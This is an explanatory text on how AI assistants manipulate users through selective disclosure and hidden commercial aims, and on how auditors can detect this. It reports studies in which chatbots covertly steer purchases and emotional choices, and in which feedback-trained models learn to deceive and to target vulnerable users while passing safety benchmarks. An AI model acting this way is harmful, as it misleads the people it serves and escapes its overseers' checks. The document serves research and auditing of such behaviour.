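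A property website could do the same with a "quiet" badge. Suppose 30% of its flats are quiet and Maya will view a flat only if it is at least 50% likely to be quiet. The website puts the badge on every quiet flat and on three in seven noisy ones, publishes the rule, and gets her to view 60% of its flats. If it had a profile of each buyer, it could show each one the least reliable badge that they would still act on. For a buyer who insists on 80%, it would put the badge on only 11% of noisy flats.

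This works only if the website follows its published rule, just as the prosecutor must report even unfavourable results. An assistant that decides what to mention after seeing the facts is closer to the seller in Hoffmann's model.

Language models can learn to persuade strategically, by choosing what to reveal. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) tested how far models could shift another model's stance on a seven-point scale this way. In conversations, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.27 points on average and a small Llama model gained 0.42. The model being persuaded was also a small Llama, so the figures don't measure how far a person would move.

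A test that judges manipulation by its effect on beliefs misses the badge case. People who use this test can still answer the objection that every description leaves something out, because the buyer's profile records which omissions matter. The writer of a printed brochure for the flat didn't know who would read it, but the assistant had "wants quiet" in its instructions when it left out the bus. If buyers end up with false beliefs about something their profiles list as important, the operator can't excuse the omission by citing a lack of space.

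### Is the aim hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying. Manipulation may cost people money, but Susser and colleagues think the deeper harm is to their autonomy, meaning their ability to make decisions that are really their own. Because the definition requires concealment, it also separates manipulation from arguments and threats, which people make openly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that the user can't see.

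Several things may be hidden at once. Maya knows that the website sells flats, but she may not know that it earns a fee when she buys one, that it used her profile to choose which facts to show her, or that it has a profile of her at all. An auditor should record each separately, because a website could tell her about the fee without telling her how it chose the facts.

Manipulation may not require concealment, however. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father thinks New York is too dangerous for his daughter to visit. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she cancels the trip out of guilt. She may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk adds the example of a woman who works in online marketing and sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches.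 She knows why she is seeing them, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children.

Klenk also objects that, if manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation as soon as the target sees through it. Whether the assistant manipulated Maya would then depend on how alert she was, and governments might find it easier to educate buyers than to restrain websites. The obvious fix is to count attempts at concealment even if they fail. Klenk notes that Susser and colleagues reject this version, but it suits an audit better than their own because an auditor can find out what the operator disclosed, but not how alert each user was.

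With an AI system, it may be unclear whether anybody had a hidden aim. The website's staff might have trained the assistant to increase bookings, and the training might have favoured answers that didn't mention the bus, even though nobody chose to leave it out. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) therefore examines incentives, intent, covertness and harm separately. A recommender system, for example, may have an incentive to make its users more predictable, because predictable users are easier to keep engaged. More generally, a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, since its reward usually depends on what they do.

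Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if it behaves as if it were reasoning or planning towards an objective, even if it doesn't think as a person does. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses this idea to distinguish a chance effect from a systematic pattern. A single description that omits the bus could be an accident. If descriptions omit it only for light sleepers, the operator needs a better explanation than chance.

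### An experiment with hidden aims

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when an assistant secretly promotes a bad choice. Each of the 233 participants considered three invented situations, either financial decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation offered one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a product that didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low initial price but an expensive subscription. The harmful responses to emotional problems were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

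Participants rated the options out of 10, talked for at least ten turns to one of three randomly assigned assistants running on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. The first assistant was meant to be useful. The second had a hidden instruction to promote a particular harmful option, and the third had the same instruction plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

| Change after the conversation | Neutral assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
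|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: towards a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: towards a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: towards the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results. Its abstract gives slightly higher figures for harmful financial changes, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with only a hidden aim.

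Harmful changes in financial decisions were about 33 percentage points more common with the hidden-aim assistant than with the neutral one, and those in emotional decisions were about 30 points more common. These changes include switches from one harmful option to another, so the figures overstate how often an assistant talked someone out of the best choice. But among people making financial decisions, the average rating of the promoted option also rose from 5.5 to 7.0 with the hidden-aim assistant, compared with 5.5 to 5.7 with the neutral one.

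Most people didn't seem to notice the hidden aim. In the financial group, 87% described the hidden-aim assistant as helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. In the emotional group, the figures were 86% and 87%. The researchers didn't ask whether the assistant had an ulterior motive, but 13% of the people who got financial advice from the hidden-aim assistant mentioned signs of one, as did 29% of those whose assistant also had the list of tactics.

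Sabour and colleagues' experiment shows that an assistant with a harmful objective can do damage. They conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm, but the experiment doesn't show that hiding the objective matters, because no group had an assistant that announced its aim. A capable assistant that argued openly for the same bad option might have done nearly as much damage. All three assistants also had the participant's personality scores, so the comparison doesn't show what tailoring added.

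The setting probably made people easier to persuade than they would be in a shop, because they were choosing among unbranded products for an imaginary user and had no money at stake. But the researchers also excluded people with physical or mental illnesses, some of whom might have been more vulnerable.

### Does it exploit a weakness or bypass reasoning?

Giving the assistant the list of tactics made no detectable difference to how many people chose badly, which is some evidence against the view that manipulation is mainly a matter of psychological tricks. But the assistant without the list was still told to consider the person's emotions and the weaknesses associated with their personality, so it may have come up with its own tricks.

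The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. In the philosopher Robert Noggle's account, people ideally believe what is true, want what they have reason to want, and feel emotions that suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what the manipulator considers ideal. For example, the assistant might manipulate Maya by telling her that a noisy flat is quiet, making her want a wine fridge she has no use for, or making her panic about a lease with months still to run.

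Under Noggle's account, the father in Barnhill's example would not be manipulating his daughter if he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty. The account is also hard to apply to a language model, because a model's ideals are hard to establish. Barnhill's version avoids both problems by using the target's own interests as the standard, but someone then has to decide what those interests are.

Sunstein's definition has a different weakness. A photograph of a sunny room appeals to Maya without much deliberation, but few people would object to it. As Klenk points out, people often have good reasons for responses they haven't thought about. To judge whether an advertisement engages reflection "sufficiently", an auditor must first judge how much reflection the decision deserves, which is presumably more for buying a flat than for buying a sandwich.

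Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has for doing so. An assistant trained only to increase bookings closely fits this description, because its training rewards any sentence that leads to a booking, whether or not it gives the buyer a reason to book. Klenk accepts that many parents of small children fit it too, and suspects that manipulation is often permissible. The definition is therefore useful as a warning sign but a poor basis for a ban.

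Looking for particular methods is often more practical than applying a general definition of manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) focuses on the mechanisms of persuasion and on harm from the process itself as well as from its outcome. If the assistant panics Maya into buying a flat, the process has harmed her even if the flat is perfectly good. An auditor can look for such pressure in transcripts without waiting to see whether she regrets the purchase.

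Checking transcripts for lies would not be enough to detect manipulation. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, the assistant with the list of tactics invented evidence in less than 4% of its replies. It promised pleasure in 30% of its replies about purchases and 46% of those about emotional problems, and distracted people from drawbacks in another 23% and 14%. People have different weak points, so a profile makes it easier to choose among such tactics. A model can also learn during training which users give in most easily.

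### Whose interests does it serve?

The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example has accurate beliefs, knows what the prosecutor wants and reasons perfectly. If the prosecutor treats her wrongly, it must be because he designed the investigation for his own benefit and she got nothing from it. Some definitions therefore require the manipulator to gain from the target's response, and Carroll and colleagues include harm among the things to examine.

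Self-interest can't be enough to make an influence manipulative, because shops also profit from honest sales. The website earns its fee even if Maya buys a flat she will love. Good intentions don't rule out manipulation either. The father in the New York case wants only to keep his daughter safe, but many people would still say he manipulated her.

Maya's interests are also hard to identify. She might pay more for quiet today and wish next year that she had chosen the shorter commute. If the assistant's questions helped form her preference for quiet, satisfying that preference is weak evidence that the assistant served her interests.

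An auditor can avoid some of this by asking whether the assistant would have given the same answer if the operator earned nothing from the sale. If the answer would then have included the bus, the fee explains its absence. This test doesn't require knowing what is best for Maya, but it misses cases where a well-meaning operator decides on her behalf. It therefore also helps to ask whether she would object if she knew why she was shown these facts and not others.

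### The case for AI persuasion

Some writers think the worry about manipulation is exaggerated and AI persuasion is often good. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, draws this conclusion from Hackenburg's large British study and from the experiments in which Lin and colleagues had chatbots discuss elections with voters. Evidence and argument mattered more in both than psychological tricks, which Stafford takes as good news about human rationality. Language models change minds the way people do, by talking and giving reasons, and they can do it with many more people at once.

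Simon makes much the same distinction. Persuasion gives people reasons that they can inspect and reject, whereas manipulation avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. Public bodies could use persuasive AI to draw people away from harmful conspiracy theories or help them stop smoking. A ban on persuasive AI would also ban these uses, and chatbots would give worse health advice if they could never argue with a smoker.

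The main objection is that Hackenburg's more persuasive models were less accurate. Stafford replies that the inaccuracy itself didn't seem to make them more persuasive, since telling a model to persuade regardless of the truth didn't help. He expects people to stop trusting models that prove unreliable. He also points out that people have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years, and that a voter who hears one side usually hears the other too.

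This defence works well for a chatbot that argues about politics, because opponents have an incentive to supply the facts it leaves out. It works less well for the home-search assistant. Maya can inspect the reasons she is given, but she can't consider a bus that nobody has mentioned, and nobody running a rival assistant would gain by telling her about it. She may not learn to distrust the website either, because people buy flats too rarely to learn much from experience. Persuading with facts answers the objection about bypassed reasoning, but it doesn't solve the problem of selective disclosure.

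### Apply the four questions

Small changes to the flat example lead to quite different answers. In the last case in this table, Maya has asked a health app to remind her about her blood-pressure tablets, using whatever messages work best.

| Case | False belief? | Hidden aim? | Exploits a weakness? | Whose interests? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant praises the light and leaves out the bus | Yes | Partly | No | Mostly the website's |
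| An agent labelled as the seller's does the same | Probably | No | No | The seller's |
| The assistant mentions the bus, but alarms Maya daily about a lease with four months to run | No | Partly | Yes | Mostly the website's |
| The website publishes the rule for its unreliable "quiet" badge | No, if she understands it | No | No | Mostly the website's |
| The assistant guesses that she sleeps badly and secretly ranks quiet flats higher | No | Yes | No | Maya's |
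| The health app makes her feel guilty about missed tablets | No | No | Yes | Maya's |

The label on the seller's agent shows Maya its motive, so she will probably discount its praise, but she still doesn't know about the bus. If she has told the agent that she needs quiet, its failure to mention the bus is serious enough to count against it, even though it is labelled.

Whether the assistant is being manipulative about the lease depends on when the lease ends. If it ended on Friday, some alarm would be justified and a reminder would be useful. With four months left, the assistant is causing alarm that the situation doesn't justify. An auditor who checks only what the assistant says about the flat will find nothing wrong.

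The badge passes three of the tests for a buyer who reads the rule and does the arithmetic. Most buyers will do neither and will take "quiet" literally, so in practice the badge fails the test of beliefs as well. An auditor should judge it by what buyers understand rather than by what the website has published.

The secret ranking, by contrast, gives Maya better results, and the website gains only a satisfied customer. Even so, she might not want a property website to guess how she sleeps from the times of her messages, and someone who objects to covert influence can object to the ranking without showing that it does any harm. The assistant can easily fix this by telling her why those flats came first and letting her turn the ranking off.

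The theories disagree most about the health app. Its messages work through guilt, which would count against it under Sunstein's definition. If the developer selects messages purely by how many tablets people take, the app is also manipulative on Klenk's account, though perhaps permissibly so. It would not be manipulative under Susser and colleagues' definition, because nothing is hidden. Maya's request should probably settle the matter, provided that she knew what kind of messages to expect and can stop them whenever she likes. She thought it through in advance and asked for help on the mornings when she wouldn't feel like doing so. Her request doesn't cover using the same guilt to sell her a premium subscription, because she agreed to it only for the tablets.

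## Audit a system for hidden steering

Suppose an auditor suspects that the home-search assistant hides the night bus from buyers who want quiet. One transcript isn't enough to confirm this, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. The assistant may have left the bus out of Maya's description by chance and mentioned it to the next buyer who wanted quiet. The auditor has to find out whether the omission depends on the buyer's profile and then, if the operator allows it, what causes it.

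### What an auditor can see

An auditor with only the public interface can open accounts, give each one a history, ask questions and keep the answers. That is enough to show that the assistant tells two kinds of user different facts about the same flat. It seldom shows why, because the auditor can't read the system prompt and doesn't know which flats earn the operator the most. The operator may also change the model without telling anyone. If the auditor tests Maya's profile on Monday and Daniel's on Tuesday, an overnight update could look like a difference in how the assistant treats them, so alternating the profiles is safer.

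An auditor with access to logs and system prompts can read the standing instructions, check which facts and profile entries reached the model, and repeat a request with one instruction removed. If the model never received information about the night bus, the fault lies in the website's database, not in the model's choice of words.

A harmless-looking prompt doesn't rule out hidden steering, because training on bookings or customer ratings may have caused the omission. To check, the auditor needs to know what the training rewarded, whose feedback it used and which conversations the developer filtered out. It also helps to compare the current model with the version from before that training. The public tests are still worth doing, because the prompt in the operator's files may not be the one customers get.

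### The paired-profile test

In a paired-profile test, an auditor gives a system the same request and facts with different user profiles and compares the answers. The test works with any level of access to the system.

1. Fix the facts. Choose the flats, list everything the assistant knows about them, and decide in advance which drawbacks are material, meaning that they could change a sensible buyer's decision.
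2. Vary one trait. One profile says that the buyer wants quiet. The neutral profile should be just as long but say something irrelevant, such as that the buyer prefers tea to coffee. Otherwise a difference could come from the length of the prompt. Names, ages and spelling stay the same.
3. Repeat the runs. Start a new conversation each time, with memory cleared, and use the same mixture of wordings for both profiles.
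4. Code the answers. Someone who doesn't know which profile produced an answer records which selling points and drawbacks appear in it. The rules should say beforehand whether "lively street" counts as mentioning the bus.
5. Compare how often each drawback appears with each profile.

The mixture of wordings matters because a small change to a request can hide steering. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) revisits an experiment in which most of 23 leading models, after a gentle nudge from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price. When users added a short request for a table, sponsored recommendations fell by a factor of 47 on average across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. An auditor who always asked for a comparison table could conclude that an assistant never steers, even while it recommended the expensive flight to customers who didn't ask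 for one.

### A worked example

Suppose the night bus appears in 176 of 200 conversations with the neutral profile (88%) and in 124 of 200 with the profile that wants quiet (62%). The gap is 26 percentage points, and its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance from one audit to the next, is

√(0.88 × 0.12 / 200 + 0.62 × 0.38 / 200) = 0.041

The 95% interval is 26 ± 1.96 × 4.1, or about 18 to 34 points. A gap that large is unlikely to arise by chance. The gap also runs in the wrong direction, since a buyer who wants quiet should hear about the bus more often than other people do.

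An auditor who runs 200 conversations per profile would usually detect a fall of about 10 percentage points from 88%. Detecting a 5-point fall reliably would take roughly 770 conversations per profile.

The calculation assumes that all 400 conversations are independent. If they cover 20 flats, with ten runs of each flat per profile, it is better to calculate the gap for each flat and base the interval on how much the 20 gaps vary. If those gaps had a standard deviation of 25 points, the interval would widen to about 14 to 38 points.

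Coding errors can distort the gap too. If the coder spots 90% of real mentions of the bus and wrongly records a mention in 5% of the other answers, and those rates are the same for both profiles, a measured gap of 26 points means a true gap of about 31. But if the assistant uses softer phrases with quiet-seekers and the coder misses more of those mentions, the measured gap will be too large. Checking a sample of answers from each profile by hand would show whether the error rates differ.

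An auditor who tests 20 drawbacks across ten profiles makes 200 comparisons. About ten of these would look significant at the 5% level even if the assistant treated everyone alike, so any gap found this way needs to be confirmed with fresh conversations.

If the gap remains after these checks, the audit has shown that the words "wants quiet" made this assistant less likely to mention the bus, for these flats, in answer to these requests, on these dates. It hasn't shown that anyone intended the omission, that buyers formed a false belief or that more of them booked a viewing. Some buyers would have read about the bus elsewhere on the page. The fee may not be the cause either, since the model could have learned to leave out the bus from the sellers' descriptions in its training data.

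Checking the flat's other drawbacks helps to narrow this down. If mentions of the service charge fall just as steeply for quiet-seekers, the assistant may simply be focusing on the subject they raised. That explanation doesn't hold if the assistant leaves out only the bus.

A gap of zero also doesn't rule out steering. If the assistant mentions the bus to 10% of quiet-seekers and 10% of everyone else, it is hiding the bus from 90% of each group. This steering isn't tailored to the user, so an auditor who reports only the gap will miss it.

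### Separate the profile from the sales instruction

With access to the system prompt, an auditor can test whether the assistant would have said the same thing without a commercial motive. Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "encourage viewings of partner properties". The auditor runs both profiles with and without it, 200 times each, and finds that the bus appears this often:

| | Neutral profile | Wants quiet |
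|---|---|---|
| Sales instruction removed | 90% | 95% |
| Sales instruction present | 88% | 62% |

Without the instruction, the assistant warns buyers who want quiet slightly more often than other buyers, as a helpful assistant would. With the instruction, it warns them much less often. The profile's effect changes from +5 points to −26, a drop of 31 points (95% interval about 21 to 41). The operator can't blame the omission on a lack of space or on the model's general habits. If the assistant had still left out the bus after the auditor removed the instruction, the auditor should have examined the training next.

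### Randomise what the system promotes

The paired-profile test measures what the assistant says. Testing whether steering changes what people choose requires an experiment in which software picks the promoted flats at random. Without random selection, 60% of buyers might view a promoted flat because the website promotes its best flats.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) used this method with 2,012 American ebook readers. Each person chose a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495 titles, using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot ran on one of five models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2). The software randomly designated one book in five as sponsored, so a reader unaffected by the promotion had about a 20% chance of picking a sponsored book.

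| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, plus "Sponsored" labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

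Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference. The instruction to persuade added 34 points, so an auditor with access to the prompt should look for a similar instruction.

Detection accuracy is the share of books a reader named as promoted that were in fact sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias scored zero, and most readers were in this group. Only 22% of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot without labels reported any bias, but those who did named the right books 80% of the time. Instructing the chatbot to be subtle reduced its sales of sponsored books by about a third and roughly halved detection accuracy. An operator who receives no complaints therefore has little evidence that its assistant isn't steering users.

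The labels and warning made surprisingly little difference, but the experiment doesn't prove that they are useless. The 5.7-point drop is consistent with anything from a 15-point fall to a 4-point rise. The group with labels also took part about two weeks after the group without them, so people weren't randomly assigned between the two. Some readers who saw a "Sponsored" label may have answered that they noticed no bias because the promotion was in plain view. The experiment does show that more than half of the people who received a warning still chose a sponsored book.

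Readers didn't seem to regret their choice of book much. When Salvi and colleagues offered them a dollar in exchange for it, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1 point in the search group. The researchers take this as a sign that readers were genuinely convinced. It may also mean that well-reviewed novels are about equally good. Flats differ more in quality, so the result may not apply to them.

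### How the chatbots sold the books

To find out what the persuasive chatbots were doing, two of the researchers read samples of conversations and listed eleven strategies. Three newer language models then labelled every description in 1,207 conversations, and a strategy counted only if all three models identified it. The researchers checked this method against their own labels on a held-out sample. It was accurate for most strategies and least accurate where labelling required judgement, such as deciding whether a description was half-hearted.

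The openly persuasive chatbots appealed to the reader's stated tastes 65 percentage points more often when describing sponsored books than other books. The difference was 33 points for the subtle chatbots. Readers more often chose a sponsored book in conversations where the difference was larger.

This doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because no group had a chatbot that persuaded without using the reader's tastes. The models also chose their own strategies in response to each conversation. A reader who talks at length about favourite novels gives the chatbot more information to use and may be easier to persuade anyway. Choosing the sponsored books at random probably limited tailoring, since a real advertiser would try to match the book to the reader.

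Two ways of making unsponsored books look worse were even more strongly associated with sponsored choices. The openly persuasive chatbots attached caveats or warnings to unsponsored books 55 points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them perfunctory descriptions 42 points more often. Descriptions of sponsored books were also 67 words longer on average. An auditor of the home-search assistant should therefore code what it says about every flat it shows, not just the promoted one, because it could mention the night bus faithfully and still steer Maya by finding something worse to say about each alternative.

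Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five models and concluded that all of them can sell. That may be true, but only about 80 people used each model in each group. In the openly persuasive group, 48% of GPT-5.2's readers and 68% of Claude Opus 4.5's chose a sponsored book. That gap could matter to an operator, so an audit should test the model the operator uses.

### When one option is plainly worse

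The harm from steering is more obvious when one option is worse for everyone facing the same choice. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used two funds that tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units on each contribution and 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and 3%. Before any change in the index, someone who contributes 45 units is left with (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 under A and (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8 under B. Someone who contributes 100 is left with 89.2 under A and 91.2 under B. Changes in the index multiply both figures equally, so the better provider for a given contribution is the same whatever the market does.

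Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini raised this to 87.2% when instructed to promote the better provider and cut it to 34.4% when instructed to promote the worse one. The model could identify the better provider, picking it 99% of the time when the researchers asked neutrally about 1,000 randomly drawn contributions.

The difference between those two figures is a useful measure for audits. Reversing the chatbot's instructions changed the share of people who chose well by 53 percentage points. The same reversal changed it by 31 points for human advisers who earned a commission but had no professional experience. Professional advisers came closer to the chatbot's figure but didn't reach it.

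Another group of investors learned that the chatbot came from their bank, and that a participant playing the bank would earn a bonus depending on which provider the investors chose. They followed its advice just as closely: 90.0% chose the better provider when the chatbot promoted it, and 35.2% did when it promoted the worse one. However, although they knew there was a conflict of interest, they didn't know which choice would earn the bonus. The worse fund also cost them only about 2 or 3% in these examples, so they may have had little reason to check the sums.

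Reversing the direction of steering is an older idea. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) tested a shopping assistant running on GPT-4 that promoted one of two products. People made a hypothetical choice between them, and about 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had promoted the other product. The steering still worked on people who noticed it, though less well.

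In that experiment, 61% of people noticed, compared with 22% of readers who used the openly persuasive book chatbot without labels. The assistant's preference is easier to see when there are only two products, and Werner and colleagues asked specifically whether it had tried to influence the choice. An operator can't use a detection rate from another company's product to show that its own customers would notice.

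### Advertisements inside answers

The steering may also be a sentence in an answer about something else. For *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that inferred each user's demographics, interests and personality from the conversation, picked a product related to the topic, and worked it into the reply. They assigned each of 179 people to a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled advertisements.

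Even in the labelled version, 49% of people noticed no advertising. Many noticed the chatbot mention a product but didn't think of it as an advertisement. People rated replies with unlabelled advertisements as more credible and helpful than replies with no advertisements, but many found the practice manipulative once they learned about it. The experiment had no version with untargeted advertisements, so it can't show what the profile contributed.

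Very few people clicked on the label, and several asked the chatbot about the advertising instead. Auditors could easily do the same by asking the assistant whether it is promoting anything and comparing its reply with the system prompt.

*You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) advises users to look for disclosure text, unfamiliar brands and sudden changes of tone. These checks might catch a clumsy advertisement for a calorie-counting app. They won't help Maya much, because every flat is unfamiliar to her and she expects a property website to recommend flats.

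Companies say they keep advertising and answers apart. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ChatGPT shows eligible users advertisements below its responses, that Google can place them within its AI Overviews, and that Anthropic promises Claude will carry no advertisements and advertisers won't influence its answers. OpenAI has also said that advertisements won't alter ChatGPT's replies. An outsider can test that claim by asking the same questions, using the same model, from accounts that see advertisements and accounts that don't. If the advertised brand appears more often in the answers themselves for accounts that see advertisements, the separation has failed.

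### How averages hide targeted behaviour

All the tests so far compare averages, but a system can behave well on average while treating a few people very badly. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how ordinary training can produce such a system in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small Llama model, rewarding replies that earned a thumbs up from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft. Most rated sensible advice highly, but a few gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged them to give in.

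Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognise them from what it knew about their character. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Nobody had told it to treat the two groups differently, but it learned to because doing so earned the most approval.

Suppose the property website's training has had a similar result. The assistant still mentions the night bus in 88% of conversations with most buyers, but in only 28% of conversations with the 2% who never question what they read. The overall rate falls by 1.2 points. To detect that fall reliably, an auditor would need about 12,000 conversations with this assistant and as many with an untargeted version. If the auditor knew which buyers to look at, 10 or 20 conversations with them and the same number with other buyers would usually be enough.

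Standard benchmarks also failed to reveal the manipulation. Williams and colleagues ran published tests for toxic language and for sycophancy, or telling people what they want to hear. With only 2% of users open to manipulation, the trained model scored no worse than it had before training. Mixing safety examples into the training improved scores on these tests but removed little of the harmful behaviour.

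Filtering the training data helped in some settings and backfired in others. In one setting where it backfired, a booking assistant whose booking tool kept failing learned to tell customers that their tickets were booked. When another model removed conversations it judged harmful from the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began to discourage people from travelling at all in ways a fact-checker would not flag, such as mentioning the weather.

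The evidence comes from simulated users and small, outdated models. The mechanism doesn't depend on either, because any system that learns from ratings can gain by finding people who give good ratings for bad service. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026), a study of chatbots trained to be empathetic, reproduces the targeting and contrasts it with training in which the model has no information about which users want validation. The model then becomes more likely to side with all users. Comparing groups of users would miss that change, but comparing the model with its version from before the training could reveal it.

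### Test groups separately and keep testing

Age and gender probably aren't enough to define the groups. The model in the therapy experiment responded to signs that a user was dependent or easily led, so an audit needs profiles of people who might be easy to exploit in the product being tested. For a property website, these could include a buyer whose lease ends on Friday, one who has just been bereaved, one who reads English with difficulty and one who agrees with everything the assistant says. Each should have its own paired-profile test and its own result in the report.

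An auditor can use logs to find groups that nobody had thought of. The auditor might start with buyers who rated the assistant highly and later complained or withdrew an offer, and look for what their profiles have in common. Some hidden behaviour will appear only when cues from the training data trigger it. Williams and colleagues point out that only the company that trained the model can check the model's answers to the examples it learned from, so an outside auditor would need the company to share those examples or run the test.

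An audit also goes out of date. The operator may change the model, the prompt or the memory system, and if the assistant keeps learning from bookings, its behaviour can drift without any deliberate change. Repeating the same test every month, and after each update, would show whether a gap of 2 points in January had grown to 15 by June. Auditors should keep some test cases secret so that nobody can tune the assistant to pass them. They should also keep some test accounts open for as long as people used the chatbot in the eight-week covert study, to see whether the assistant mentions fewer drawbacks as it learns more about the user.

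### Automated detectors and developers' evaluations

Reading thousands of conversations takes a lot of work, so researchers have tried to automate it. Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025), in *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, generated 630 conversations in which a chatbot recommended a product on request, recommended one without a request, or recommended nothing. Given one example of each type, GPT-4 classified the conversations with 86.4% accuracy. A model small enough to run on the user's device reached 78.6%. Running such a model locally would let people check their conversations without sending them to anyone.

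The three kinds were equally common in that collection, but unrequested sales pitches may be rare in real logs. Suppose a detector catches 86% of them and wrongly flags 7% of other conversations. If 1% of 10,000 conversations contain a pitch, it will flag 86 that do and 693 that don't, so somebody still has to read the flagged conversations. The categories also don't suit a shopping assistant very well. Maya asked for flats, so she requested every recommendation she gets, and the detector wouldn't flag the missing bus.

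Developers run their own manipulation tests. Google published early results for Gemini 3 Pro with the model's release documents in 2025. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the full evaluation by Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, which involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided money between two funds or chose between two invented food supplements. They then either read a set of cards or talked to Gemini, gave their opinion again and decided whether to act on it, in some cases with what they believed was their own bonus.

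Every version, including the cards, argued for one side. One group's chatbot had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another group's chatbot also had a hidden goal, but it had no instructions to use those tactics and was instructed not to deceive anyone. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the first chatbot's replies contained at least one of eight manipulative tactics, compared with 8.8% of the second's.

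Yet the first chatbot often changed no more minds than the second. Appeals to fear and guilt were even correlated with smaller changes of belief, though they may not have caused the difference. Counting tactics is therefore a poor way to predict influence, and Akbulut and colleagues recommend measuring the two separately. The results also varied by subject and country. Gemini had the most influence on financial choices and the least on health, and results from India differed from the British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A model that passes a test on one subject in one country may therefore still need testing on other subjects and in other countries.

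This is a much more demanding evaluation than most products get, but it would probably miss the home-search assistant's main fault. The eight tactics include false promises, social pressure and invented urgency, but not leaving out a drawback. An assistant that calmly described the sunny living room and never mentioned the bus could score zero. The 8.8% figure comes from a chatbot that still had a hidden goal, so it doesn't measure how often Gemini manipulates people when the operator has given it nothing to sell.

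Benchmarks, which test a model on a standard set of situations, are cheaper. Akbulut and colleagues describe several, including DarkBench, which tests for manipulative design patterns such as sycophancy and tactics for keeping users engaged, and PersuSafety, which tests whether models refuse unethical persuasion tasks. These benchmarks record what a model does but can't show whether it would change a person's mind. Many would also start from a blank user profile, so they may miss faults that appear only once the profile contains information.

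### What simulated users can and can't replace

To test a long conversation thousands of times, an auditor will probably have a second language model play the buyer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) finds that simulated users are more polite than people and ask more questions, so the results are a poor guide to how often real buyers would hear about the bus. A simulated Maya who asks whether the bedroom is quiet at night may get an honest answer that the real Maya never thought to ask for. The test scripts should therefore include buyers who ask very little.

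In Google DeepMind's evaluation, by contrast, Gemini used manipulative tactics more often in simulated conversations than in conversations with people. *Lost in Simulation* also reports that simulated users were especially poor stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so relying on them could make an audit much less accurate for some groups than for others.

Simulated users are even worse at judging the service they receive. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a simulated user that asked two AI agents for a logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered image files and the other delivered only prompts for making them, but the simulated user was about equally pleased with both. Similarly, AI Realtor's simulated buyers predicted real people's choices only modestly better than guessing.

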